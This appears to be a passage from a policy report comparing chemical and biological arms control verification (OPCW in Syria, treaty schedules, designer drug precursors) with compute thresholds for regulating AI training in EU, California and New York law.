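Inspectors also found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 outstanding issues with it and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or whose fate nobody has verified. Inspectors could tell from gaps and inconsistencies that something was missing, but not where it was. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither. In 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the treaty, but it still did not submit a full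 declaration.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Four days later, in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW*, Arias (2024) said it was common knowledge that Syria had not declared its full chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) blames the former government for 11 years of obstruction.

Syria's new authorities let inspectors in, and visits began in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 and judged that at least two could be declarable under the treaty. By May that number had risen to at least four. At one location, samples from corroding buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

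That month a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), which republishes a UN News account of a Security Council briefing. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that access to sites and documents from the new government had made the discovery possible. Syria's representative cited 32 visits and more than 60,000 pages of documents. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly.

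Inspectors can arrive too late even when a government is willing to cooperate. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed a visit, and the OPCW asked the authorities not to move the cylinders. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they found 14 large, empty storage containers and no cylinders. The next day, officials said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation, but inspectors can no longer examine the cylinders intact.

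Syria is an extreme case, since war made many places dangerous to visit and few governments obstruct inspectors for so long. But it allows a direct comparison between verifying correctness and verifying completeness, because the same organisation attempted both there. The organisation supervised the destruction of the declared chemicals within a few years. It found the hidden munitions only after a change of government brought access, documents and people willing to talk, none of which an inspectorate can supply for itself.

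OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior reported in November 2026 that the organisation's teams had confirmed the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014.

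## Control by list and control by purpose

Besides its Schedules, the CWC has a purpose rule, which covers every toxic chemical and depends on what the owner intends to do with it. Under this rule, the bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 would have been illegal even if they had held an unlisted chemical. The BWC has a purpose rule but no list.

### What each rule does

Arms control lawyers call the purpose rule the general purpose criterion. Under the treaty text reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the criterion applies whether or not the chemical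 is on a Schedule.

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, applies the rule to chlorine. A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if someone releases the gas to hurt people. The post adds that the drafters wanted the treaty to cover toxic chemicals not yet developed, which no list could do.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules only identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." A government therefore can't defend a stockpile by pointing out that the chemical in it is unlisted. A paint factory may use a listed precursor to make paint, as long as its government declares it.

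The purpose rule leaves no gaps, but inspectors can't measure intention. The phrase "types and quantities" gives them a little help, because they can check whether the amount fits the stated use. A hospital laboratory with a few milligrams of saxitoxin can plausibly say that it is for medical tests, but one with a kilogram can't. This reasoning works only if legitimate users need much less of the chemical than a weapon would. It fails for chlorine, because waterworks store it by the tonne and an attacker needs only a few cylinders.

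With a list, two chemists who test the same sample will agree on whether the substance is on Schedule 1, whatever they think of its owner. But the list covers only the substances its drafters knew about and could agree on.

### From Salisbury to the Schedules

On 4 March 2018, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. More people were exposed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, and one of them died. The agent belonged to a group known as Novichoks and was not on any of the CWC's Schedules. Kimball notes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that the Soviet Union developed Novichoks during the Cold War, years before the CWC came into force.

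Before the agent was added to Schedule 1, the purpose rule already made it a chemical weapon, but the declaration rules hardly applied to it, because reporting of unscheduled organic chemicals begins at 30 tonnes a year or more. A state could have made a few kilograms for what it called defensive research without telling the OPCW. Once the agent was on Schedule 1, the same work would need an approved facility, a declaration and inspections, and the amount made would count towards the national ceiling of 1 tonne.

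Changing a Schedule is easier than changing the rest of the treaty. Under *Article XV* of the CWC, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the members support it. With 193 members, that means 65. Changes to the annexes follow a shorter procedure. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records how it went:

| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
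|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 226 |
| 14 December 2018 | The director-general circulates an evaluation | 285 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 316 |
| Within 90 days of receiving the recommendation | One member objects | |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all members adopts the change | 633 |
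| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 826 |

The last date comes from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

If nobody had objected, members would have approved the change automatically around mid-April 2019, and it could have taken effect that October, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. Kimball identifies Russia as the objector and reports that it changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the dispute ended without anyone asking to speak. The chair brought down the gavel once for both proposals, and the delegates applauded.

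This was the first change to the Schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. The agents already existed by then, so the Schedules were 23 years late in covering them, though only a little over two years passed between the attack and the change. States proposed adding the agents only after the attack revealed the gap.

The delay did limited harm to the ban itself, because the purpose rule had covered the agents all along. The new entries also describe families of chemicals, including some that nobody has used. When the three governments made their proposal, the example they gave for each family had no known registry number.

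### Substitutes for listed drug ingredients

Drug control is a harder test of lists than chemical weapons control, because many criminals want a new way to make amphetamine, while few governments want a new nerve agent.

The United Nations convention against drug trafficking, adopted in Vienna in 1988, requires governments to keep chemicals from reaching illegal drug laboratories. It lists them in two tables. Table I contains mainly the precursors that matter most for making a drug, and Table II mainly solvents, acids and other common industrial chemicals. Controls on Table I are stricter, and importing countries can ask for notice before a shipment leaves. The European Union (EU) applies the convention through its own categories and puts the most critical precursors in Category 1.

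Criminals responded with what the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) calls designer precursors. These are close chemical relatives of a listed substance, designed to fall outside the list, with no known legitimate use outside research. The Commission traces a series of substitutes for BMK, a fragrance ingredient and key precursor of amphetamine. The EU listed the first, APAAN, in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. By 2018 APAA had replaced it. Criminals expected the EU to list APAA too and had already begun moving to MAPA. The EU listed both in 2020 and seizures of both declined, but the next substitutes were ready.

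The Commission also gives yearly totals for all key precursors seized in the EU. The last column below shows when the EU listed substitutes for BMK.

| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional precursors seized (tonnes) | Newly listed BMK substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.38 | 4.58 | |
| 2013 | 53.40 | 37.34 | APAAN |
| 2014 | 11.67 | 3.40 | |
| 2015 | 7.22 | 8.85 | |
| 2016 | 15.63 | 6.56 | |
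| 2017 | 35.64 | 13.88 | |
| 2018 | 70.29 | 10.70 | |
| 2019 | 38.88 | 14.00 | |
| 2020 | 36.09 | 6.51 | APAA, MAPA and two others |
| 2021 | 16.59 | 7.27 | |
| 2022 | 40.79 | 6.82 | EAPA |
| 2023 | 131.14 | 14.18 | DEPAPD |

Seizures of designer precursors fell by 78 per cent in the year after the EU listed APAAN, but by 2018 they were almost ten times their 2015 level. After the 2020 listings they fell by 54 per cent in a year, then rose nearly eightfold by 2023, when designer precursors made up about 90 per cent of the total.

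These totals are rough evidence of what listing achieves, because they include precursors for other drugs and depend on how hard the police looked and on a few large hauls. Seizures of traditional precursors fell even more steeply in 2014, by 91 per cent, which the listing of APAAN can't easily explain. The Commission's account of individual substances is more convincing, because they disappeared after the EU listed them and similar chemicals replaced them.

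Part of the problem is that criminals can design a replacement in less time than the EU takes to list a substance. Listing can easily take a year, including public consultation and two months in which the Council and the European Parliament can object.

Officials also have trouble recognising the replacements. Police carry devices that shine a laser at a sample and compare the scattered light with a library of known substances. A new precursor is not in the library, and it often has no registry number, standard name or customs code of its own. So an outdated list also weakens the identity condition, because port officers can't tell what the substance is or whether it is legal.

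The EU's "catch-all clause" works somewhat like a purpose rule, because it lets member states act against suspicious transactions in unlisted chemicals. The Commission concludes that it did not work well. The clause allows countries to adopt such powers but doesn't require it, and only a few did. Authorities found it hard to gather enough evidence to justify stepping in when a chemical was unlisted. The clause on external trade also let them stop a shipment but not seize it.

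### Listing whole families

Governments have since begun to list families of precursors. In March 2024 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which decides what goes into the convention's tables, added several groups of derivatives to Table I. Authorities had never detected most of these substances, so the substances did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in making drugs. Every member of the Commission voted to add them anyway. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have also extended their national controls to families or derivatives.

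The European Commission considered two ways to do the same. Both start from a base molecule and list a range of changes to it. The narrower version would cover 100 to 200 substances and let someone with a legitimate use for a small quantity just notify the authorities. The broader one would cover 300 to 400 and require a special licence for any quantity. Under either version, dealing in an obscure chemical would be illegal unless the user had declared a reason, which reverses the usual presumption.

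There is some evidence that listing substances as a class works. The United States listed fentanyl-related substances this way in February 2018, and China did so in April 2019. The European Commission cites testimony from the US Department of Justice that the American listing significantly slowed the arrival of new variants. But the department is not a neutral judge of American drug law, and the result may not carry over to variants of a precursor.

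Broader families also affect people who have nothing to do with drugs. Some companies told the Commission that restrictions on access to chemicals had already made research harder and more expensive. The Commission expects criminals to get around the new lists eventually, but it argues that the broader version would probably last longer before it needed changes.

Chemical weapons inspectors face a milder form of this problem. A drug laboratory makes money from every batch and can switch ingredients within months. A government that wants chemical weapons has less need to avoid the Schedules, because it can leave what it makes undeclared, as Syria did. How quickly a list goes out of date therefore depends on how many people gain by getting around it and how easily they can do so.

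### Chemicals that software can find

AI could make new substitutes easier to find. An OPCW working group of 15 experts examined the subject in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that appeared in March 2026. The report estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents could be similarly lethal but fall outside the present controls. Software that proposes new molecules could help someone search through them. The report cites a 2022 study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known agents.

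To turn a prediction into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance and test whether the prediction was right. The report notes that a lack of practical skill, equipment and access to ingredients has historically held such people back. It adds that reaction-planning software and laboratories that customers operate remotely may weaken some of those barriers. Inspectors and customs officers who watch for purchases of chemicals and equipment may then see only part of the activity.

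The group recommends that the OPCW use the same kinds of software to look for dangerous chemicals that are not on the Schedules, and for "blind spots" where someone could avoid listed precursors. This could shorten delays like the 23 years the Novichoks spent off the list. It would not shorten the 20 months it took for a proposed change to take effect, because states would still have to propose and adopt each change. Publishing a list of newly found dangerous chemicals would also reveal them to everyone else. Family entries reduce that risk because they can cover a chemical without naming it.

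The purpose rule needs no change because it already bans all of these chemicals as weapons, including those not yet invented. The working group's concerns are about detection.

### Why the BWC has no schedules

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This general purpose criterion is much like the one in the CWC and is two decades older. But the BWC has no annex specifying which agents governments must declare or how much of each.

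The most important technical reason is that living agents reproduce, so a material balance can't work for them. Suppose a culture of baker's yeast doubles every two hours. After 20 doublings, or 40 hours, a milligram would become about a kilogram if food and space held out. If yeast were a controlled agent with a declaration threshold of 100 grams, a laboratory could be far below the threshold when inspectors left on Monday and well above it by Wednesday, without buying anything except sugar.

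The difficulty comes from reproduction rather than biological origin. The toxins ricin and saxitoxin come from living things but don't multiply, so a stock of either can't grow on its own. Both treaties cover them, and the CWC lists them in Schedule 1.

The second difficulty is that the same laboratories do medical and military work. A vaccine developer and a weapons programme both need the pathogen, equipment to grow it, and staff who know how to handle it safely. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so finding one in a sample proves little. A nerve agent in the wrong place is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone has an innocent use for it.

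A list of pathogens is still possible. Governments already use such lists to license laboratories and control exports, and a laboratory can reliably identify a known microbe. Of the five conditions, biology does reasonably well on identity but fails on accounting. Updating is also becoming harder, because a list of known pathogens would miss new viruses designed by AI. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) quotes the chair of the current talks on recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

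Politics mattered at least as much in 1972. The United States had given up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, so negotiators settled for a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Inspectors might not have found the programme, but the treaty did not provide for any.

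### The 2001 protocol

In the 1990s members began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have added inspections. The draft used a list of agents and toxins, together with other signs such as high-security containment, vaccine production and work for a national defence programme, to decide which facilities a state had to declare. It did not rely on the amount a laboratory held. An international organisation would have visited some declared facilities at random and investigated suspected violations.

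The CWC treats unscheduled organic chemicals in much the same way, using tonnage as a rough guide to which sites have versatile equipment. Tonnage means little in biology, so the drafters of the protocol needed other guides.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters thought that some declarations and visits would be better than none. Both sides could have been right, because a visit to a declared vaccine plant, like a routine chemical inspection, gives little assurance about a hidden laboratory, but it does make it harder for a state to keep its account of its declared facilities consistent.

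Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. No inspector checks the returns, and in a typical year a large share of members send nothing. Other governments can still use a return to notice that a laboratory has appeared or changed its work, but they can't tell from it whether anything has been left out.

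### The talks that end in December 2026

The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2022 conference set up the working group that is now discussing verification. The group began in 2023 and by August 2026 had spent 50 working days on substantive issues, with ten left. Its tenth and last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

After the August session, the treaty's support staff calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because delegates can withdraw their agreement to a paragraph if they don't agree on the whole report, and the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, although in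 August the United States also questioned wording about "legally binding" verification.

Even if members agree on the draft in December, it would not create inspectors. It proposes another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding. It would also give the BWC a body to advise members on scientific developments, which the OPCW already has. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

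The warning is well founded. Russia's procedural objections limited the annual meeting of members to one day in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Russia had raised the same objections in the previous two years.

### The American proposal

The United States unexpectedly returned to the subject in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead international work on enforcing the BWC. He promised that AI would check compliance in a way "that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details of the proposal.

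The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House and the State Department released no plan for the system, and that the United States submitted no working paper to the talks that December. At a lunchtime event American officials held in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in and compare their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. The Trench concludes that the president did not have a concrete system in mind.

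The suggestions are useful, but most concern what governments do within their own borders. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could improve how they collect, compare and interpret information.

A comparison with the OPCW's plans supports this. The OPCW's working group also recommends AI for handling declarations, including a search for inconsistencies and anomalies. Compulsory chemical declarations give such a system plenty of figures to compare, and inspectors can visit a plant when the figures look odd. A system for the BWC would have voluntary returns, many of them missing, and whatever it could find in public sources. If it flagged a laboratory, nobody would have the right to go and look. (A member can complain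 to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.)

### Chemistry or biology?

An AI treaty could include a purpose rule, and existing treaties already provide part of one. The CWC and the BWC ban the development of chemical and biological weapons by any method, so a state that used an AI model to help design such a weapon would already be violating them. AI lacks a list of what inspectors should examine. Whether such a list is possible depends partly on whether AI is more like chemicals or more like microbes.

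The resemblance to biology is strongest once a model exists. The 200-gigabyte file from the earlier example could be copied in less than three minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, much faster than the yeast multiplies. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. An inspector who found one copy would not learn how many others existed, and a developer who deleted a copy in front of witnesses would prove very little about whether others remained.

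Like biology, AI is also hard to control by purpose. The same model, running on the same chips, can help one user develop a medicine and another plan an attack. Even a truthful account of the developer's intentions would not show what users will do. Chemical producers have that problem too when they sell to strangers, but they can sell a given tonne of precursor to only one customer, while an AI developer can offer the same model to many.

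Chemistry is the better comparison for how developers make the most capable models. Large training projects need thousands of high-end chips for months. Chips don't reproduce, each one is in one place at a time, and the buildings that house them are large and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can therefore count chips much as they count drums of chemicals, although developers have needed fewer operations over time to reach a given level of ability.

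Unlike a contagious disease, which needs no equipment once it is spreading, a copied model needs chips to run, and running thousands of copies at once takes a great many. So even after training, the number of chips a person has limits what they can do with the file, though the limit may be loose for someone who needs only one copy.

On balance, finished models are more like what the BWC covers, while the training that produces them is more like what the CWC covers. A treaty that tracked copies of models would face the accounting problem that kept quantities out of biological arms control. A treaty that controlled large-scale training would have a better chance of working, provided inspectors arrived before the training finished.

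The history of designer precursors suggests that the choice of what to list matters as much as the stage. AI developers have commercial reasons to stay just outside a costly rule, and could do so legally by changing their products. They also release new models several times a year, so a list of named models that took 20 months to amend, as Schedule 1 did after Salisbury, would be out of date before it came into force. Drafters would need something closer to a family entry, covering any model with a given measurable property, including models that nobody has built yet.

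## Training compute as the controlled quantity

The European Union, California and New York already regulate any AI model whose training took more than a certain number of operations, whatever its name and whoever built it. None of these laws provides for international inspections, but they are the best evidence so far of how training compute works as a controlled quantity.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can carry out 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, 53,000 A100s would take ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them, so a developer would need more of them, or newer ones, to finish in that time.

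### The estimate

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for a language model's training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens (text fragments). The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

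Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number in use. If the model in the example used 50 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, although the file of weights would be just as large. The formula also covers only pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, so it leaves out any compute the developer uses afterwards.

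Two engineers who know N and D will calculate the same training compute, so compute does fairly well on the measurement condition. But Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring the total. They thought the details hardly mattered, because developers were using about four times as much compute each year. At that rate, a 20 per cent error changes the date at which models cross a threshold by about seven weeks. This reasoning works well for a rule that only requires developers to report. It is less convincing for a treaty that forbids anything above the threshold, because developers would aim to finish just below it, where a 20 per cent error could decide whether a model is legal.

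### Legal lines in December 2026

| Rule | Line (operations) | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a transparency report and report critical incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
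| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Enacted | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government, share the results of safety tests, report on the security of the weights |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal rule has replaced the executive order. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November 2026, but it remains a proposal. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a federal floor for AI legislation.

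None of these thresholds limits how much compute a developer can use. In the EU, a model that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut that presumption. California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures.

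The laws also differ in which computation they count. A recital of the EU act includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, and names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that other models generate for training). California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. So a developer that used a quarter of its computation to generate synthetic data could correctly report different totals for the same model under the two laws.

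California's legislature expected the definition to become outdated. It acknowledged in the law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The California Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). An earlier version of the bill would have let officials change the definition themselves, but under the final law only the legislature can.

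### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to choose which models to examine more closely. One reason is that a developer has to decide how many chips to reserve, and for how long, before training begins, when there is no model to test. California's law takes these plans into account. Its definition of a frontier developer, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold.

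Compute is also hard to cut without losing capability. A smuggler can relabel a drum of chemicals without weakening its contents, but a developer that halves its training compute and changes nothing else gets a worse model. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a predictable curve as developers increase parameters, data and compute. Models that predict better are usually more capable, which makes them more useful to malicious users.

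Finally, a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written when California's governor was questioning such thresholds, points out that without one, regulators would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities on every new model. Large companies could afford these tests, but many start-ups could not. Other ways of identifying important models, such as counting their users, work only after release.

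Outsiders can also check compute to some extent, for example through companies that rent out chips. But even a perfect count would be useful only if 10²⁶ training operations produced about as much capability next year as they do now.

### A line that loses its meaning

A fixed amount of training compute does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of many tests into a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

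If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, matching it t years from now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ FLOP. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The requirement halves in less than five months and drops below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. Makers of designer precursors had to look for a chemical just outside the list, but AI developers can fall below a fixed threshold without trying to evade it, just by improving their training methods.

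The calculation may exaggerate how quickly dangerous abilities reach small developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In its invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with a hundredth of the compute might therefore get much less than the full sixfold gain each year.

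Still, some models outperform others trained with much more compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula, which uses both parameters and tokens, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Llama model therefore took about a fifth as much compute, and it came out only seven months after Falcon.

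Hooker also complained that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. When she wrote, no model in use had reached 10²⁶, so that threshold rested on a prediction that danger would come from larger, future models. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models could cross the threshold over time, bringing more developers under the law.

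### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. He thinks better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth in ability in recent years, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

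The total apparently includes everything after pre-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The post calls the news very bad for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because projects too small to monitor could become dangerous sooner than planners assumed.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside the companies, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest ones may well have taken more compute. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. His point is fair for the coming months, but if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rival would need less than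 2 × 10²⁵ a year later.

Nesov also revised his estimate for an earlier group of Claude models. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 50,000 chips, and now guesses about a quarter as many operations on half as many chips. The operations estimate fell further because he now thinks Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which the same chips perform about half as many operations a second. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips had run and for how long, but not the number format, could therefore be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two.

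Under California's law, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue is high enough that it must then publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold, so it may not require one for most of what Anthropic released in 2026. The EU's lower threshold would cover a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below California's threshold.

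### What the count leaves out

Efficiency changes how much ability each training operation adds from one year to the next. Even within a single year, some operations add much more than others, especially those used for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pre-training. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. o1 was probably the same model as GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, although o1 also spent longer on each answer.

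Kaplan uses the same two models to criticise limits based on pre-training loss. The models have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

California includes reinforcement learning in a model's compute total, but gives those operations the same weight as any others. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 0.9 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and a second uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ for pre-training alone. The first model totals 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stays below the threshold, while the second exceeds it. If the methods are otherwise alike, the first model is probably more capable.

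Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because later stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. This advice quickly became outdated. Epoch AI estimates that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and reports that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025.

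A model's training total excludes inference compute, the computation it uses when it runs after training. A user who lets a model work longer on a problem often gets a better answer, and *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the cap on an AI agent's computation changes how difficult a task it can solve. Epoch AI adds that tools such as web search or a coding environment also improve performance without further training. A finished model can therefore become more capable while its training total stays the same, whereas a drum of phosgene does not become more poisonous after it is produced.

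Distillation leaves a bigger gap in controls on training compute, because a small "student" model can learn to copy the predictions of a large "teacher" with much less compute than it would need to learn the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability using 3 per cent of the compute. Developers now use the method routinely. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the predictions of a larger one.

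The training compute total for a student model depends on how much of the teacher's compute counts toward it. Suppose the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and the student has 40 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. The teacher also makes a prediction for each token, using two operations per parameter.

| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's line |
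|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About an eighth |
| That and the teacher's predictions | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | About half |
| Both of those and the teacher's training | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | More than five times |

A rule that counts only the compute used to train the student model misses the ability it gained from its teacher. Counting the teacher's compute as well solves this, but the rule then covers every tiny model distilled from that teacher, including one that only corrects spelling on a phone. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

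### First filters and moving lines

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and recommend using it only to decide which models to examine. Evaluations would then determine which precautions a developer must take. The CWC uses tonnage in much the same way for unscheduled organic chemicals.

A compute threshold can flag many harmless models, because the only consequence is an unnecessary test for each. It should miss few dangerous ones, because nobody examines the models it misses. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is therefore already too high if some of the most capable models of 2026 were trained with less. For now, 10²⁵ is more defensible.

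A regulator could also move the compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include tests showing that models above the current threshold are safe, and falling costs, which would otherwise push more and more developers with few resources over it. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. The Transformer essay proposes raising it after each generation of models that turns out to be safe, because the aim is to catch new dangers when they first appear, probably in the largest models. If the aim is instead to know about everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall. The essay explicitly sets aside this longer-term problem.

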